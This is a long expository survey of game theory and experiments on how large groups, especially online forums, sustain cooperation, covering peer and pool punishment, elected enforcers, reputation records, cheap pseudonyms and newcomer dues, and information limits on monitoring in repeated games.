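Suppose three members of one of Fehr and Gächter's groups contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing. The contributors earn 24 tokens each. The free-rider earns 44, compared with the 32 she would have earned by contributing. Three punishment points reduce her earnings to 30.8, which is just enough to make free-riding less profitable than contributing. A member who assigns all three points pays 4 tokens.

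If the free-rider contributes everything from then on, each of the others earns 8 more tokens in every later round. The two members who left the punishing to someone else gain as much from this as the punisher does, and they end up 4 tokens better off than she is. Punishment is therefore a public good too. Leaving it to others is called second-order free-riding, because it concerns enforcing the norm rather than following it. A member can contribute all her tokens and still free-ride in this way, just as a courteous commenter may never report a rude one.

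The problem gets worse as a group grows. In the earlier example of 100 members, where each gets back 0.03 of a contributed token, each of the others gains only 0.6 tokens a round when one free-rider starts contributing. Together they gain 59 tokens a round, but if punishing her still costs 4 tokens, the punisher needs seven rounds to recover them.

Even when punishing would pay for itself, members face what the sociologist Andreas Diekmann in 1985 called the volunteer's dilemma. Let punishing cost k, and let each of N members gain b if at least one of them does it. If all members are alike and cannot coordinate, they are in equilibrium when the chance that none of the others will act is exactly k/b. Each member then holds back with probability (k/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is

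(k/b)^(N/(N−1))

If k is half of b, the chance that nobody acts is 25% for two members, 40% for four and almost 50% for 100. In the group of 100, the chance that two or more act when one would have been enough is about 15%. Members of a large forum without moderators may thus ignore one insult and answer the next with more rebukes than it needed.

Group members sometimes coordinate on who will punish. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) varied how much it cost each member to punish. They found that groups tacitly left the job to the strongest member, the one with the lowest cost of punishing, even when she lost money by doing it. This requires members to know who is strongest, which is easier in a laboratory group than among thousands of strangers.

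### Antisocial punishment and retaliation

Peers may also punish the wrong people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a game much like Fehr and Gächter's with students in 16 cities. They counted punishment as antisocial if its target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. In some cities students punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some this removed the benefit of allowing punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. So peer punishment seems to help most where people already agree about what deserves it.

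Fehr and Gächter's players could not easily take revenge, because they learned how many punishment points they had received but not who had assigned them. In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let players strike back at whoever had punished them. About a quarter of all punishments drew retaliation. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups without punishment, where most people free-rode. A forum member who publicly rebukes another also risks retaliation.

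Punishment can therefore raise contributions and still leave a group worse off. The largest recent test, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%. The best predictor of this effect was whether players could communicate, which fits Ostrom's finding that fines left groups better off only after a discussion.

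*The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) tested whether people would join groups that punish despite these costs. In each of 30 rounds, the 12 members of a population chose between a group in which members could reward and punish one another and a group in which they could not. At first 63% chose the group without sanctions. By the last round 93% chose the group with sanctions, where they contributed 19.3 tokens out of 20 on average, against 3.2 in the other group. The members did the punishing themselves, although the experiment is sometimes taken as support for central authority.

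Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. The results met all the criteria for a successful replication in five laboratories. In Oxford, only 64% of participants ended up in the group with sanctions. In both Oxford and Warsaw, members of that group did not earn significantly more than the others in the last round. In most laboratories, the sanctioning group earned less than the other group during the first few rounds and more after the fifth. The system worked even though most cooperators were second-order free-riders, with only about 20% of high contributors punishing low contributors. Lo Iacono and colleagues leave open whether it would work as well in larger populations.

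### Punishing people who do not punish

One answer to second-order free-riding is to punish second-order free-riders. Boyd and Richerson analysed this in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). They first considered members who punish only defectors. Such members can survive if one person gains more from the group's cooperation than she loses by coercing everybody else, but this condition is hard to meet in a large group.

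They then considered what they call moralistic strategies. A moralist keeps the norm, punishes anyone who breaks it and also punishes anyone who fails to punish. Suppose that nearly everyone is a moralist, that keeping the norm costs c, and that each of the other N − 1 members takes h from an offender. Keeping the norm is the better choice when

c < (N − 1)h

A member who skips her share of the punishing faces the same combined penalty. Enforcement also requires little of members in this state, because hardly anyone offends. A larger group now helps because it has more punishers, provided that they all notice the offence.

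The condition depends on c and h but not on the norm's benefit to the group. Moralists can therefore stabilise any behaviour that burdens those who do it, even if it helps nobody. On a forum, they could sustain a norm of checking claims before posting them or, if members treated silence as an offence, a norm of denouncing a rival forum. The model explains how a norm lasts once it is common but not how it becomes common, because a few moralists among many defectors would lose too much by punishing them all.

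Three experiments that Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay published in 2008 also give reason to doubt that people behave like moralists. Participants neither rewarded those who had punished defectors nor punished those who had not, though they did support people who had rewarded cooperators. If this holds more widely, members who police a forum cannot count on the others' support, even when the others benefit from it.

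### Paying for enforcement in advance

Groups can also pool their resources to pay for enforcement. In *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested this with 48 groups of four. Members could contribute to the public good and also pay into a fund used to fine the lowest contributor. The fund was itself a public good, since members who paid nothing into it still benefited from the threat of fines, but people paid into it anyway. Those who trusted others least gave little to the public good when there was no fund, but were especially willing to support the fund when there was one. Yamagishi's explanation was that people who see the need for cooperation but don't expect it from others will pay for a system that makes trust less necessary.

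Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues compared punishment by peers and by an authority using a mathematical model in *Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons* (2010). Peer punishers pay only when they find someone to punish, while pool punishers pay beforehand, like villagers who hire a sheriff, even if nobody misbehaves. Players imitate those who earn more, and can choose not to play.

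A punishment pool fails when it punishes only defectors. Once nobody defects, cooperators who don't pay into the pool earn slightly more than those who do, so others imitate them until the pool has no money and defectors return. Peer punishment does better in this case because it costs nothing as long as nobody defects. The pool becomes stable if it also punishes people who don't pay for enforcement, known as second-order free-riders. In a group of peer punishers where nobody defects, it is impossible to tell who would punish a defector, whereas everyone can see who has paid into a pool. The pool can therefore fine second-order free-riders before anyone defects, and it replaces peer punishment. The population earns less as a result, because it has to fund the pool even when there are no defectors to punish.

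Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski found the same preference in people in *An Economic Experiment Reveals that Humans Prefer Pool Punishment to Maintain the Commons* (2012). Most participants chose the pool when it also punished cooperators who did not pay for punishment, even though they had to pay for the pool when there was nobody to punish. A forum that pays its moderators from a subscription charged to every member resembles this arrangement, because no member can benefit from the moderation without paying for it.

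A group can also centralise punishment without a fund. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), members could transfer their power to punish to one another. Peer punishment alone failed to overcome free-riding in this experiment, but groups that could transfer the power sustained cooperation. Cooperators who did not want to punish gave their power to members who were willing to punish on the group's behalf.

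### Elected and appointed enforcers

In that experiment the members decided who should hold the power, and other evidence suggests that this matters. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) worked with farmers in Uganda who already belonged to the same producer cooperatives. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), 1,543 farmers from 50 cooperatives took part. They played a public-goods game in which a single monitor could punish. In some groups the monitor was picked at random, and in others the farmers elected one by secret ballot. Contributions rose under a randomly chosen monitor and rose further under an elected one.

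Baldassarri and Grossman attribute the difference to legitimacy, meaning that people respond more readily to an authority they accept as rightful. But elected monitors were disproportionately male and locally born, and they were richer and more educated than the typical farmer, so part of the effect may have come from these traits rather than from the vote.

*Strike one hundred to educate one*, an experimental study of collective sanctions, cites a meta-analysis in which punishment by peers was more effective than punishment by a central authority. It adds that the reverse is true when group members elect the authority. If so, an appointed moderator may get less cooperation than the members could get by punishing each other.

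Voting does not always help. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted participants by their behaviour in an earlier game and put cooperative and uncooperative people into separate groups. Every group had an institution with rules, monitoring, rewards and punishments. When the experimenters fixed the rules and set high punishments, even the uncooperative groups generally complied and contributed a lot. When the groups could vote on how the institution developed, the uncooperative ones failed to build one that worked. The Ugandan farmers, by contrast, belonged to working cooperatives and voted only on who would hold an existing power. An election may therefore strengthen an authority among people who mostly want the norm, while people who mostly don't want it will vote for weak enforcement.

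### Errors and costs of a single enforcer

A central enforcer solves several problems of peer punishment. Everyone knows who should act, so a defector gets one penalty instead of none or many. A member who resents her penalty cannot take revenge on another member for it, and an enforcer outside the game has little to fear from her. A single enforcer can also apply one standard, which the students in Fehr and Gächter's changing groups never found.

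These advantages don't guarantee more cooperation if the enforcer can't tell accurately what others contribute. Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, gave players imperfect information about one another's contributions over 30 rounds. Giving one member all the power to punish ended perverse punishment but did not increase cooperation. This fits the deterrence condition, under which missed and wrongful penalties weaken deterrence whoever imposes them.

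In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015) let players move between different punishment arrangements. Their theory suggested that people would choose a central authority unless contributions were very hard to observe. In the experiment, the authority's success depended on how visible contributions were and how much antisocial punishment people avoided under it. A central enforcer is thus most attractive where peers behave badly, even if she makes mistakes. But a sole enforcer's mistakes stand unless somebody can overrule or replace her, while group members can decline to join in when a peer misjudges someone.

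The way a group pays its enforcer can also distort her judgement. *Punishment*, a review of how people and other animals punish, reports that in an experiment in Liberia, punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee, not when they profited from punishing.

Someone has to pay that fee. In *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011), groups voted on whether to have a formal scheme, informal sanctions by peers or no sanctions. They chose peer sanctions surprisingly often and used them well, and their support for the formal scheme depended on its cost. Most online forums avoid the expense by relying on volunteers, who collect no fines and spend their own time and effort on enforcement.

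## Strangers who rarely meet again: reputation and cheap pseudonyms

An enforcer has to know who did what, and a member who wants to punish someone herself has to meet that person again. Neither is certain in a large discussion, where an insult may come from an account the victim has never seen before and will never see again. Game theorists study this situation with random matching models, which *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys. In each round, N players form random pairs, play a prisoner's dilemma (a two-person game related to the public-goods game), and then separate. In the anonymous version, a player sees what her partner did, but not who the partner was or what happened in any other pair.

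Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0 each. If only one defects, she gets 1 + g and her victim gets −l. The examples below set g and l at 1, so a lone defector gets 2 and her victim gets −1. A player then gets 1 more in the current round by defecting than by cooperating, whatever her partner does, and her partner cannot retaliate.

### Contagious punishment

The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only their own experience. Everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who defects or meets a defection then defects on every later partner. A victim who cannot find the culprit punishes whoever comes next, and defection spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the person who started it.

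In a large population the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, because defectors rarely meet one another. If one person in a population of 1,000 defects, about 64% are defecting ten rounds later. In a population of a million, it takes 20 rounds to reach a similar share. Until then the original defector gets 2 from nearly every partner, and afterwards she gets almost nothing. With these payoffs, she does better to cooperate if her discount factor is at least 0.5 in a population of two, about 0.93 in a population of 1,000 and about 0.97 in a population of a million. The threat weakens slowly as the population grows, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of N.

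It is harder to explain why a victim would pass the infection on. Suppose a player meets a defector in the first round. She can infer that probably nobody else has defected yet. Defecting on her next partner would gain her 1 but speed up a collapse that will hurt her too. A patient player may prefer to keep cooperating and slow the contagion, and if all victims reason like this, the threat of contagion won't deter the original defector. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that Kandori could rule this out when l is large, because an infected player then loses too much by cooperating with someone who may defect. But the necessary l becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

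Mistakes are a more serious problem because, as under a grim trigger, a single one ends cooperation for good.

### Ellison's amnesty

In 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison repaired the threat by making it milder. After each round all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they forget the past and cooperate again. A player who starts a contagion loses less when such an amnesty is possible, so Ellison set its probability at the level where a player who has met only cooperation is just willing to keep cooperating. A player who has met a defection knows that a contagion is already spreading. Many of the people she might infect would soon catch it from somebody else, so defecting does less additional damage and she prefers the immediate gain. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain cooperation for any g and l. In the population of 1,000, players with a discount factor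 of 0.99 would need a 6% chance of amnesty after each round, which would end an outbreak after about 16 rounds on average.

Ellison also found a way to do without the random number. Players can treat Mondays as one game, Tuesdays as another and so on, and respond to a Monday's defection only on Mondays. If the discount factor is 0.99 from one day to the next, it is 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, from one Monday to the next, which is just high enough to deter the first defection in a population of 1,000.

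Amnesties let cooperation survive independent mistakes, but only if mistakes are rare across the whole population. In a large forum where somebody slips in almost every round, a new outbreak of defection begins as soon as the last one ends. Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement*, point out that the classic models leave out such noise, and conclude that community enforcement suits low-stakes relationships, such as exchanging advice.

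People who always defect do more damage than people who defect by mistake. Wolitzky and the economist Takuo Sugaya proved in 2020 that if each player has even a small independent chance of being a constant defector, anonymous cooperation collapses in a large enough population, however patient the others are. One more constant defector makes almost no difference to what everyone else experiences, so an ordinary player loses almost nothing by behaving like one. Any open forum is likely to have a few such members, so contagion is a poor explanation of how large forums stay civil.

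### Experiments with anonymous strangers

Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, tested contagious punishment by varying how many players met at once in a population of 12. When six people meet, a defection immediately spreads to five others, so the punishment returns to the defector sooner than when two people meet. Full cooperation earned each player 1 whatever the group size, and defecting gained a player 0.5. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. In theory, cooperation is an equilibrium for gains from defecting of up to 0.65 in groups of six and 0.40 in pairs, so players should resist the temptation to defect in groups of six but not in pairs.

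Most of the players were robots that followed Kandori's strategy, and the human players knew this.

| Population | Players meeting at once | Cooperation by humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 human, 11 robots | 6 | 80% |
| 1 human, 11 robots | 2 | 36% |
| 2 humans, 10 robots | 6 | 42% |
| 6 humans, 6 robots | 6 | 6% and 10% (two sessions) |

The difference between the top two rows supports the theory, although only 22 people took part in those sessions. When Duffy and Xie reduced the gain from defecting to 0.3, which made cooperation an equilibrium for pairs too, the cooperation rate in pairs rose to 69%. People evidently understood that defecting would lead others to defect against them, and responded to how soon that would happen.

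But cooperation almost disappeared when half the population was human, even though it was still an equilibrium. Duffy and Xie attribute this to uncertainty about what the other humans would do, which also explained why larger groups failed in the repeated-dilemma experiments described earlier. They did not test a population of 12 humans because they expected almost no cooperation. Human players were willing to spread defection. Once they or someone they had met had defected, they defected between 74% and 97% of the time, depending on the session.

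Strangers cooperate more when they have more information about how others play. Duffy and Xie cite a 2009 experiment in which Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found that monitoring other players' choices could significantly raise cooperation under random matching. In a later experiment with trust games, information about past play significantly increased trust and reciprocity.

### Records in place of memory

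Kandori also proved that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with her conduct. A partner who has never met her can then punish her for defecting without punishing anyone else.

How well this works depends on what goes into the record. Suppose it lists only a member's own actions, like a count of her rude replies. When she meets someone with a bad record, she should punish him by defecting, but this would harm her own record as much as an unprovoked defection would. Wolitzky explains that this system fails if she gains more by defecting against a cooperator (g) than against a defector (l). Since the harm to her record is the same in both cases, anyone willing to punish a defector would be even more willing to cheat a cooperator, so no rule can reliably make her punish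 defectors without also cheating cooperators.

Heller and Mohlin (2018) found in *Observations on Cooperation* that cooperation can survive a few committed defectors if defecting gains a player more against a defector than against a cooperator (l > g). This holds even if each player sees only a small random sample of their partner's past actions. Players cooperate if they see no defections in the sample, sometimes defect if they see one, and defect if they see two or more.

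A record that also lists what the partner did removes the ambiguity. In one scheme Wolitzky describes, a member's record stays good as long as both players cooperated or both defected in every past meeting. She can then defect against someone with a bad record without damaging her own, because that person defects too. The scheme is harsh because a member who cooperates and is cheated also gets a bad record. Forums have a simpler remedy if members can refuse to deal with someone. The record then doesn't need to distinguish justified punishment from cheating, because nobody is tempted to walk away from a partner she expects to cooperate. Ignoring a rude member is therefore easier to sustain as a punishment than being rude back.

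People also have to record each other's behavior honestly. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other after a sale. According to research that Wolitzky cites, sellers in 2006 and 2007 often waited for the buyer's rating and, if it was bad, gave the buyer a bad rating in return. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings, probably for that reason.

### A judge without police

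Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled a specialist who keeps the records. They drew on the law merchant, a body of commercial rules in medieval Europe, and on the Champagne fairs, where merchants from distant places traded goods and promises. A merchant could deliver poor goods and leave before anyone noticed, and no state could pursue him. Private judges heard disputes but had little power to enforce a judgment against somebody who had gone home.

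Milgrom and colleagues began with merchants who all know how everyone else has behaved. If a merchant cheats, his next partner cheats him, while he has to deal honestly. He then has a clean slate. This rule deters cheating if

δ ≥ max[l/(1 + l), g/(1 + l)]

The first term ensures that a cheat accepts his punishment, and the second ensures that an honest merchant does not want to cheat. With g and l at 1, the threshold is 0.5 for any number of merchants, compared with 0.93 for contagion among 1,000 people and 0.97 among a million. In this model, it does not matter that two particular merchants rarely meet, as long as each merchant's next partner learns what he has done.

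Keeping everyone informed about everyone else would take too much effort in a large community, so in the model merchants ask a judge before they trade whether a partner has left any earlier judgment unpaid. A merchant who has asked can complain to the judge if his partner then cheats him, and the judge can award damages. A cheat pays the damages because the judge would otherwise record the debt, and future partners would refuse to deal honestly with him.

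This arrangement also addresses second-order free-riding. Merchants would rather let others pay to check records and bring complaints. But a merchant who has not checked his trading partner's record cannot use the judge to settle a dispute, so he helps enforce the norm by protecting himself. The system works only if inquiries, complaints and damages do not cost too much relative to how often merchants trade and how much they gain. The judge must also be reasonably honest, because he could demand bribes from honest merchants by threatening to damage their reputations. Milgrom and colleagues showed that the system can survive some threats of this kind, but they did not examine every form of extortion.

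A forum moderator who kept accurate records but could not delete or ban would work in much the same way. She could only tell members whom to avoid. This is enough only if members ask her and if being avoided hurts the offender. A merchant loses his business if nobody will trade with him, but somebody who posts insults for pleasure may not care whether anyone replies politely.

The model shows that such a system could work, but historians dispute that it describes the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public rather than private institutions enforced contracts there. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* also mentions research that casts doubt on whether the law merchant existed as a legal code. The fairs are therefore weak evidence that a large community can do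 without a moderator with real power.

### Members who edit their own records

Even an honest record-keeper helps little if members can remove what they dislike. Restaurants, for example, sometimes pay customers to take down bad reviews. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies a very large population in which each player sees the signal her latest action produced, then chooses whether to disclose or erase it. Partners see only what she has disclosed, not how many times she has played.

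Pei proved that players who can erase any bad signal almost always defect if they stay long enough, even though staying longer gives them more to gain from a good name. Such a player can always keep the record she has, so her prospects never get worse. She will cooperate only if it substantially improves them, which can happen only a limited number of times. Once her record is as good as it can be, she has no reason to cooperate again. If people stay for a long time, either most of them reach this point or they cooperate very rarely on the way there.

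Some cooperation can survive at intermediate lifespans if g is larger than l. Pei's example divides people into juniors, who have never cooperated, and seniors, who have cooperated at least once. Seniors now defect on everybody, while juniors cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with each other, because they hope to become seniors. If people stay too long, the population fills with seniors, who then mostly meet each other, so becoming one is no longer attractive.

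A forum that lets members delete unpopular comments together with their scores gives them something close to this power. The forum can let authors withdraw the text, which may well be an improvement, but it should keep the score or a note of the removal.

### Newcomers' dues

A member who cannot edit her record may still be able to abandon it by taking a new name. In the late 1990s, somebody who called herself Kim and claimed to be 15 deceived an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Many parents stopped posting after they learned of the deception. The group began to check that members really had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001) recount the case in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* and ask whether a community can avoid that suspicion when anyone can return under a new name.

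In their model, the public record lists everything that has happened under each name. Players meet at random and, as in the examples above, a lone defector gets 2 and her victim −1. If names are permanent, defecting on those who broke the rules in the previous round is enough to sustain full cooperation, apart from mistakes. This fails if members can change names freely, because a member can cheat and return in the next round as a newcomer whom everybody trusts. A grim trigger would deter such cheating only until somebody's first mistake. In a large population, even punishing a defection by having everyone defect for a limited time fails, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

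Cooperation survives if newcomers pay dues. Suppose that 10% of members leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Members in good standing cooperate with one another, except that a veteran who meets a newcomer defects with probability q, while the newcomer has to cooperate. A veteran who cheats gains 1 and must then return under a new name. The chance that she is still there in the next round is 0.9. If veterans are collecting dues in that round, she loses 2 when she meets a veteran, because she gets −1 instead of 1. She loses 1 when she meets another newcomer, because she gets 1 instead of the 2 she could have taken as a veteran. Since 90% of the people she may meet are veterans, her average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Cheating does not pay if

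0.9 × 1.9 × q ≥ 1

so veterans have to collect dues about 58% of the time. Each payment costs the newcomer 2 and gives the veteran 1, which wastes 1. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 0.95. In general it is 1 − a/(2 − a), where a is the share of members who leave each round, so if 20% leave, it falls to about 0.89.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can do substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must be enough better off than newcomers that nobody wants to start again under a new name, and the least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans. Genuine newcomers lose out even though they have done nothing wrong, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. The result applies where members enforce the norms themselves. Friedman and Resnick recommend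 explicit rules with central enforcement wherever possible.

### Waiting periods, karma and fees

Dues also matter where a moderator can ban people, since a banned member loses only what it takes to replace her account. Many forums make new accounts wait before they can post. In the example, a member stays for ten rounds on average, so her membership is worth 10. If new accounts had to sit out one round, cheating once and returning would be worth 2 + 0.9² × 10 = 10.1, which is more than 10, so the forum would need a wait of two rounds. Every newcomer would then lose 1.9, compared with an average net loss of about 0.53 per member under the dues system, because nobody gains from the waiting. Newcomers lose less in real waiting periods if they can read in the meantime, but the wait then also deters less. Waiting periods don't stop a person who has registered spare accounts in advance.

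Karma thresholds require a member to earn a certain score from other members' votes, as on Slashdot, before she gets a privilege. They come closer to dues, because a newcomer must first write posts that benefit existing members. They work only if the privilege is worth having and the score is hard to earn dishonestly.

An entry fee is simpler still, and wastes nothing if everyone can afford it. Friedman and Resnick object that people value money differently. Suppose that rich members care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. To stop a rich member from cheating and paying again, the fee F must satisfy 0.9 × 0.01 × F ≥ 1, so it must be at least 111. Membership is worth only 10 to poor members, so they will stay away. A fee low enough to admit them would let rich members cheat and buy new names. The $5 registration fee mentioned earlier can therefore stop casual troublemakers without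 stopping a determined one.

Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person a single pseudonym for life within a given community. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies one name for each person, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from learning which name belongs to whom. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature appears on a letter the signer never reads. Members can then trust newcomers who use a certified name, because a cheat cannot get another one. Somebody still has to decide how many forums each name covers. If it covers many, a bad reputation follows its owner to all of them, but so does everything else she has written, including what she told a support group.

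## Large groups with noisy information: how much monitoring cooperation needs

Permanent names let a community punish the right person, but only after somebody has noticed what that person did. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) begins with an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that if he doesn't do his part, the result will be "the abandoning of the whole project". Hume thought a thousand people could not do the same, because they would have trouble agreeing on a plan and even more trouble carrying it out, with each looking for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

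The neighbours' threat is a grim trigger, so a single accident sets it off. If each member has the same 1% chance of a lapse as before, a group of five gets through 95% of rounds without one, a group of 100 gets through 37%, and a group of 1,000 gets through about one in 23,000. A thousand people who stop cooperating after any failure will therefore stop almost at once, but if they ignore failures, the threat deters nobody.

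Hume's remedy was government. In "Of the Origin of Government" (Hume Texts Online), he argued that small present temptations lead people away from larger but distant interests, so they must appoint magistrates to punish offenders. He expected magistrates to be no better than anyone else, but he explained in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (also on Hume Texts Online) that their position gives them a more immediate interest in keeping order. He acknowledged that passion may still lead them to neglect it. Hume was describing people with low discount factors. Recent theory gives a reason why even patient people may need an enforcer in large groups.

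### When one member barely changes what others see

A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, among many other outcomes. Most folk theorems fix the number of players and let δ approach 1. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) instead fixed δ and studied players who see only a noisy public signal of what the group did.

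Two numbers, ε and γ, limit how much one member's action can affect the public signal. Suppose one member changes her action and everyone else carries on as before. For anything the public might observe, let P be its probability before the change and P′ its probability afterwards. The signal meets the condition if P ≤ e^ε·P′ + γ and P′ ≤ e^ε·P + γ. If ε and γ are close to zero, her action barely changes what the public is likely to see, so defection is hard to detect. Computer scientists call this condition differential privacy and use it to make sure that a published statistic reveals little about any one person in a database.

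The proof is short. Scale the payoffs so that the worst possible round is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. A member then gives the present round a weight of 1 − δ and the average of all later rounds a weight of δ. If defecting gains her g now, that is worth (1 − δ)g to her. The others can punish her only by responding to the signal, and her defection hardly alters its probabilities, so it lowers the expected value of her future by at most ε + γ. She complies only if (1 − δ)g ≤ δ(ε + γ), which means that

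g ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]·(ε + γ)

With δ = 0.9 and ε + γ = 0.001, the largest gain that any system of threats can deter is 9 × 0.001 = 0.009 of the difference between the best and worst possible rounds, which is less than 1%. In the earlier example with 100 members and mN = 3, a member's payoff can range from 0.03 to 3.97 units of effort. Withholding a unit of care gains her 0.97, about 25% of that range, so she would withhold it. For the same signal to deter her, δ would have to be at least 0.996.

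Signals of this kind are common in large groups. Suppose that after each round somebody announces the share of members who kept the norm, with a random error whose typical size does not depend on the size of the group. One member changes the true share by only 1/N, and Pai and colleagues show that ε + γ then falls almost as fast as 1/N. The same problem arises for firms that restrict output to keep prices high but see only the market price. Reworking such a signal cannot make it more revealing, so a forum that publishes a monthly civility score, for example, gives its members very little reason to be civil, however it calculates the score.

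The theorem also rules out some bad outcomes. A large group with a poor enough signal cannot maintain a pointless norm, such as denouncing a rival forum, if members follow it only because they fear punishment.

### Information per member

Sugaya and Wolitzky let the number of members, their patience and the quality of their information vary together. In their model, each member chooses an action, and chance helps determine her individual outcome. She may intend to check a claim, for example, and forget. These errors occur independently across members. Everyone then sees a public signal that depends on the outcomes.

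In one of their examples, each member's payoff is the share of members who cooperate, minus a fixed amount if she cooperates herself. The signal is a single bit, which is 0 if everybody cooperated and 1 if anybody defected. If members never slip, this bit is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because a lone defector always changes the signal and everyone can respond by defecting too. When members sometimes slip, the signal in a large group is 1 in nearly every round, whatever any one member does. No other one-bit signal would work either. For a given δ, the number of bits the group needs in each round grows in proportion to N.

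Their measure of information is channel capacity, C, from communication theory. It is the most that one round's signal can be expected to reduce an observer's uncertainty about what all the members did. A yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most one bit. A count of lapses among 1,000 members has 1,001 possible values, so its capacity is at most about ten bits. A signal that accurately marks each of those members as good or bad can carry 1,000 bits.

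Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large. C/N is the information per member in each round, and a member with discount factor δ cares about roughly the next 1/(1 − δ) rounds. The ratio is therefore large when the group can learn almost nothing about a typical member over the period that matters to her, which leaves her with almost no reason to comply.

The proof starts from the fact that a member can influence the signal only as far as the signal carries information about her own outcome. Because members slip independently, the information about each of them adds up to no more than C, so the average member's share is at most C/N. Sugaya and Wolitzky combine this with a limit on incentives that Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derived in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*. The average gain that members forgo by complying cannot exceed

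k·R·√([δ/(1 − δ)]·C/N)

where R is the range of possible payoffs and k depends on how often people slip.

This limit is very loose for real groups. If members slip 1% of the time, k is about 140, and with a one-bit signal and δ = 0.99, the limit does not fall below R, the whole range of payoffs, until the group has about 1.3 million members. The theorem explains how the need for information grows with the group, but it is too loose to predict the size at which a particular forum will fail.

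It also concerns the average member, so a few people may still have strong incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a seller who is tempted to supply poor goods to many buyers, none of whom can gain by cheating. Watching the seller is enough to keep trade honest for any number of buyers, although the information per player is tiny. A forum where only a few prolific members are tempted to misbehave could likewise maintain cooperation by watching those few.

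The form of the information matters more than the size of the group. If members learn only a total, such as the catch from a fishery, C stays about the same as N grows, and patience has to grow at least in proportion to N. If there is a separate signal about each member, C grows with N and the condition no longer depends on group size. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite eBay and Airbnb ratings as an example of such signals.

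The limit would still apply if a mediator saw the signal privately and advised each member what to do, because it depends on how much information exists, not on who has it. (The anonymous strangers discussed earlier had a different problem, since each of them knew something but nobody could combine the information.) A moderator therefore has to find out more about what individual members do, not just interpret a poor signal.

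### Random audits

A moderator does not have to watch everyone all the time. Suppose that in each round every member has the same small chance of being audited, and an audit shows the whole group who the member is and what they did. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that such audits can sustain cooperation if (1 − δ)N·log N/C approaches zero as the group grows. This is only slightly stricter than the condition that cooperation requires under any scheme. The two differ by a factor of log N (6.9 for 1,000 members and 11.5 for 100,000), so a better scheme could reduce the information needed by no more than about that factor.

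The proof divides time into long blocks. A member's audits give her credits or debits, which decide how well the others treat her in the next block. Her total depends only on her own audits, so she cannot gain by interfering with somebody else's, and over a long block good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Occasionally, a member's luck is so extreme that her total is too large to be fully rewarded or punished in the next block. She then has no reason to keep cooperating, and everyone's behaviour has to change until the current block ends.

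In a larger group, this could happen to more members. But the chance of it happening to any one member falls exponentially as the group collects more information about her in each block. The information per member therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of N to keep it unlikely that this happens to anyone in the group.

### Why a large group cannot rely on a general breakdown

A grim trigger needs no individual records, because everyone's prospects improve or worsen together. Sugaya and Wolitzky studied all schemes of this kind, including those in which two camps have opposite interests. Under the best one in a symmetric game, the group stops cooperating if the number of lapses exceeds a threshold.

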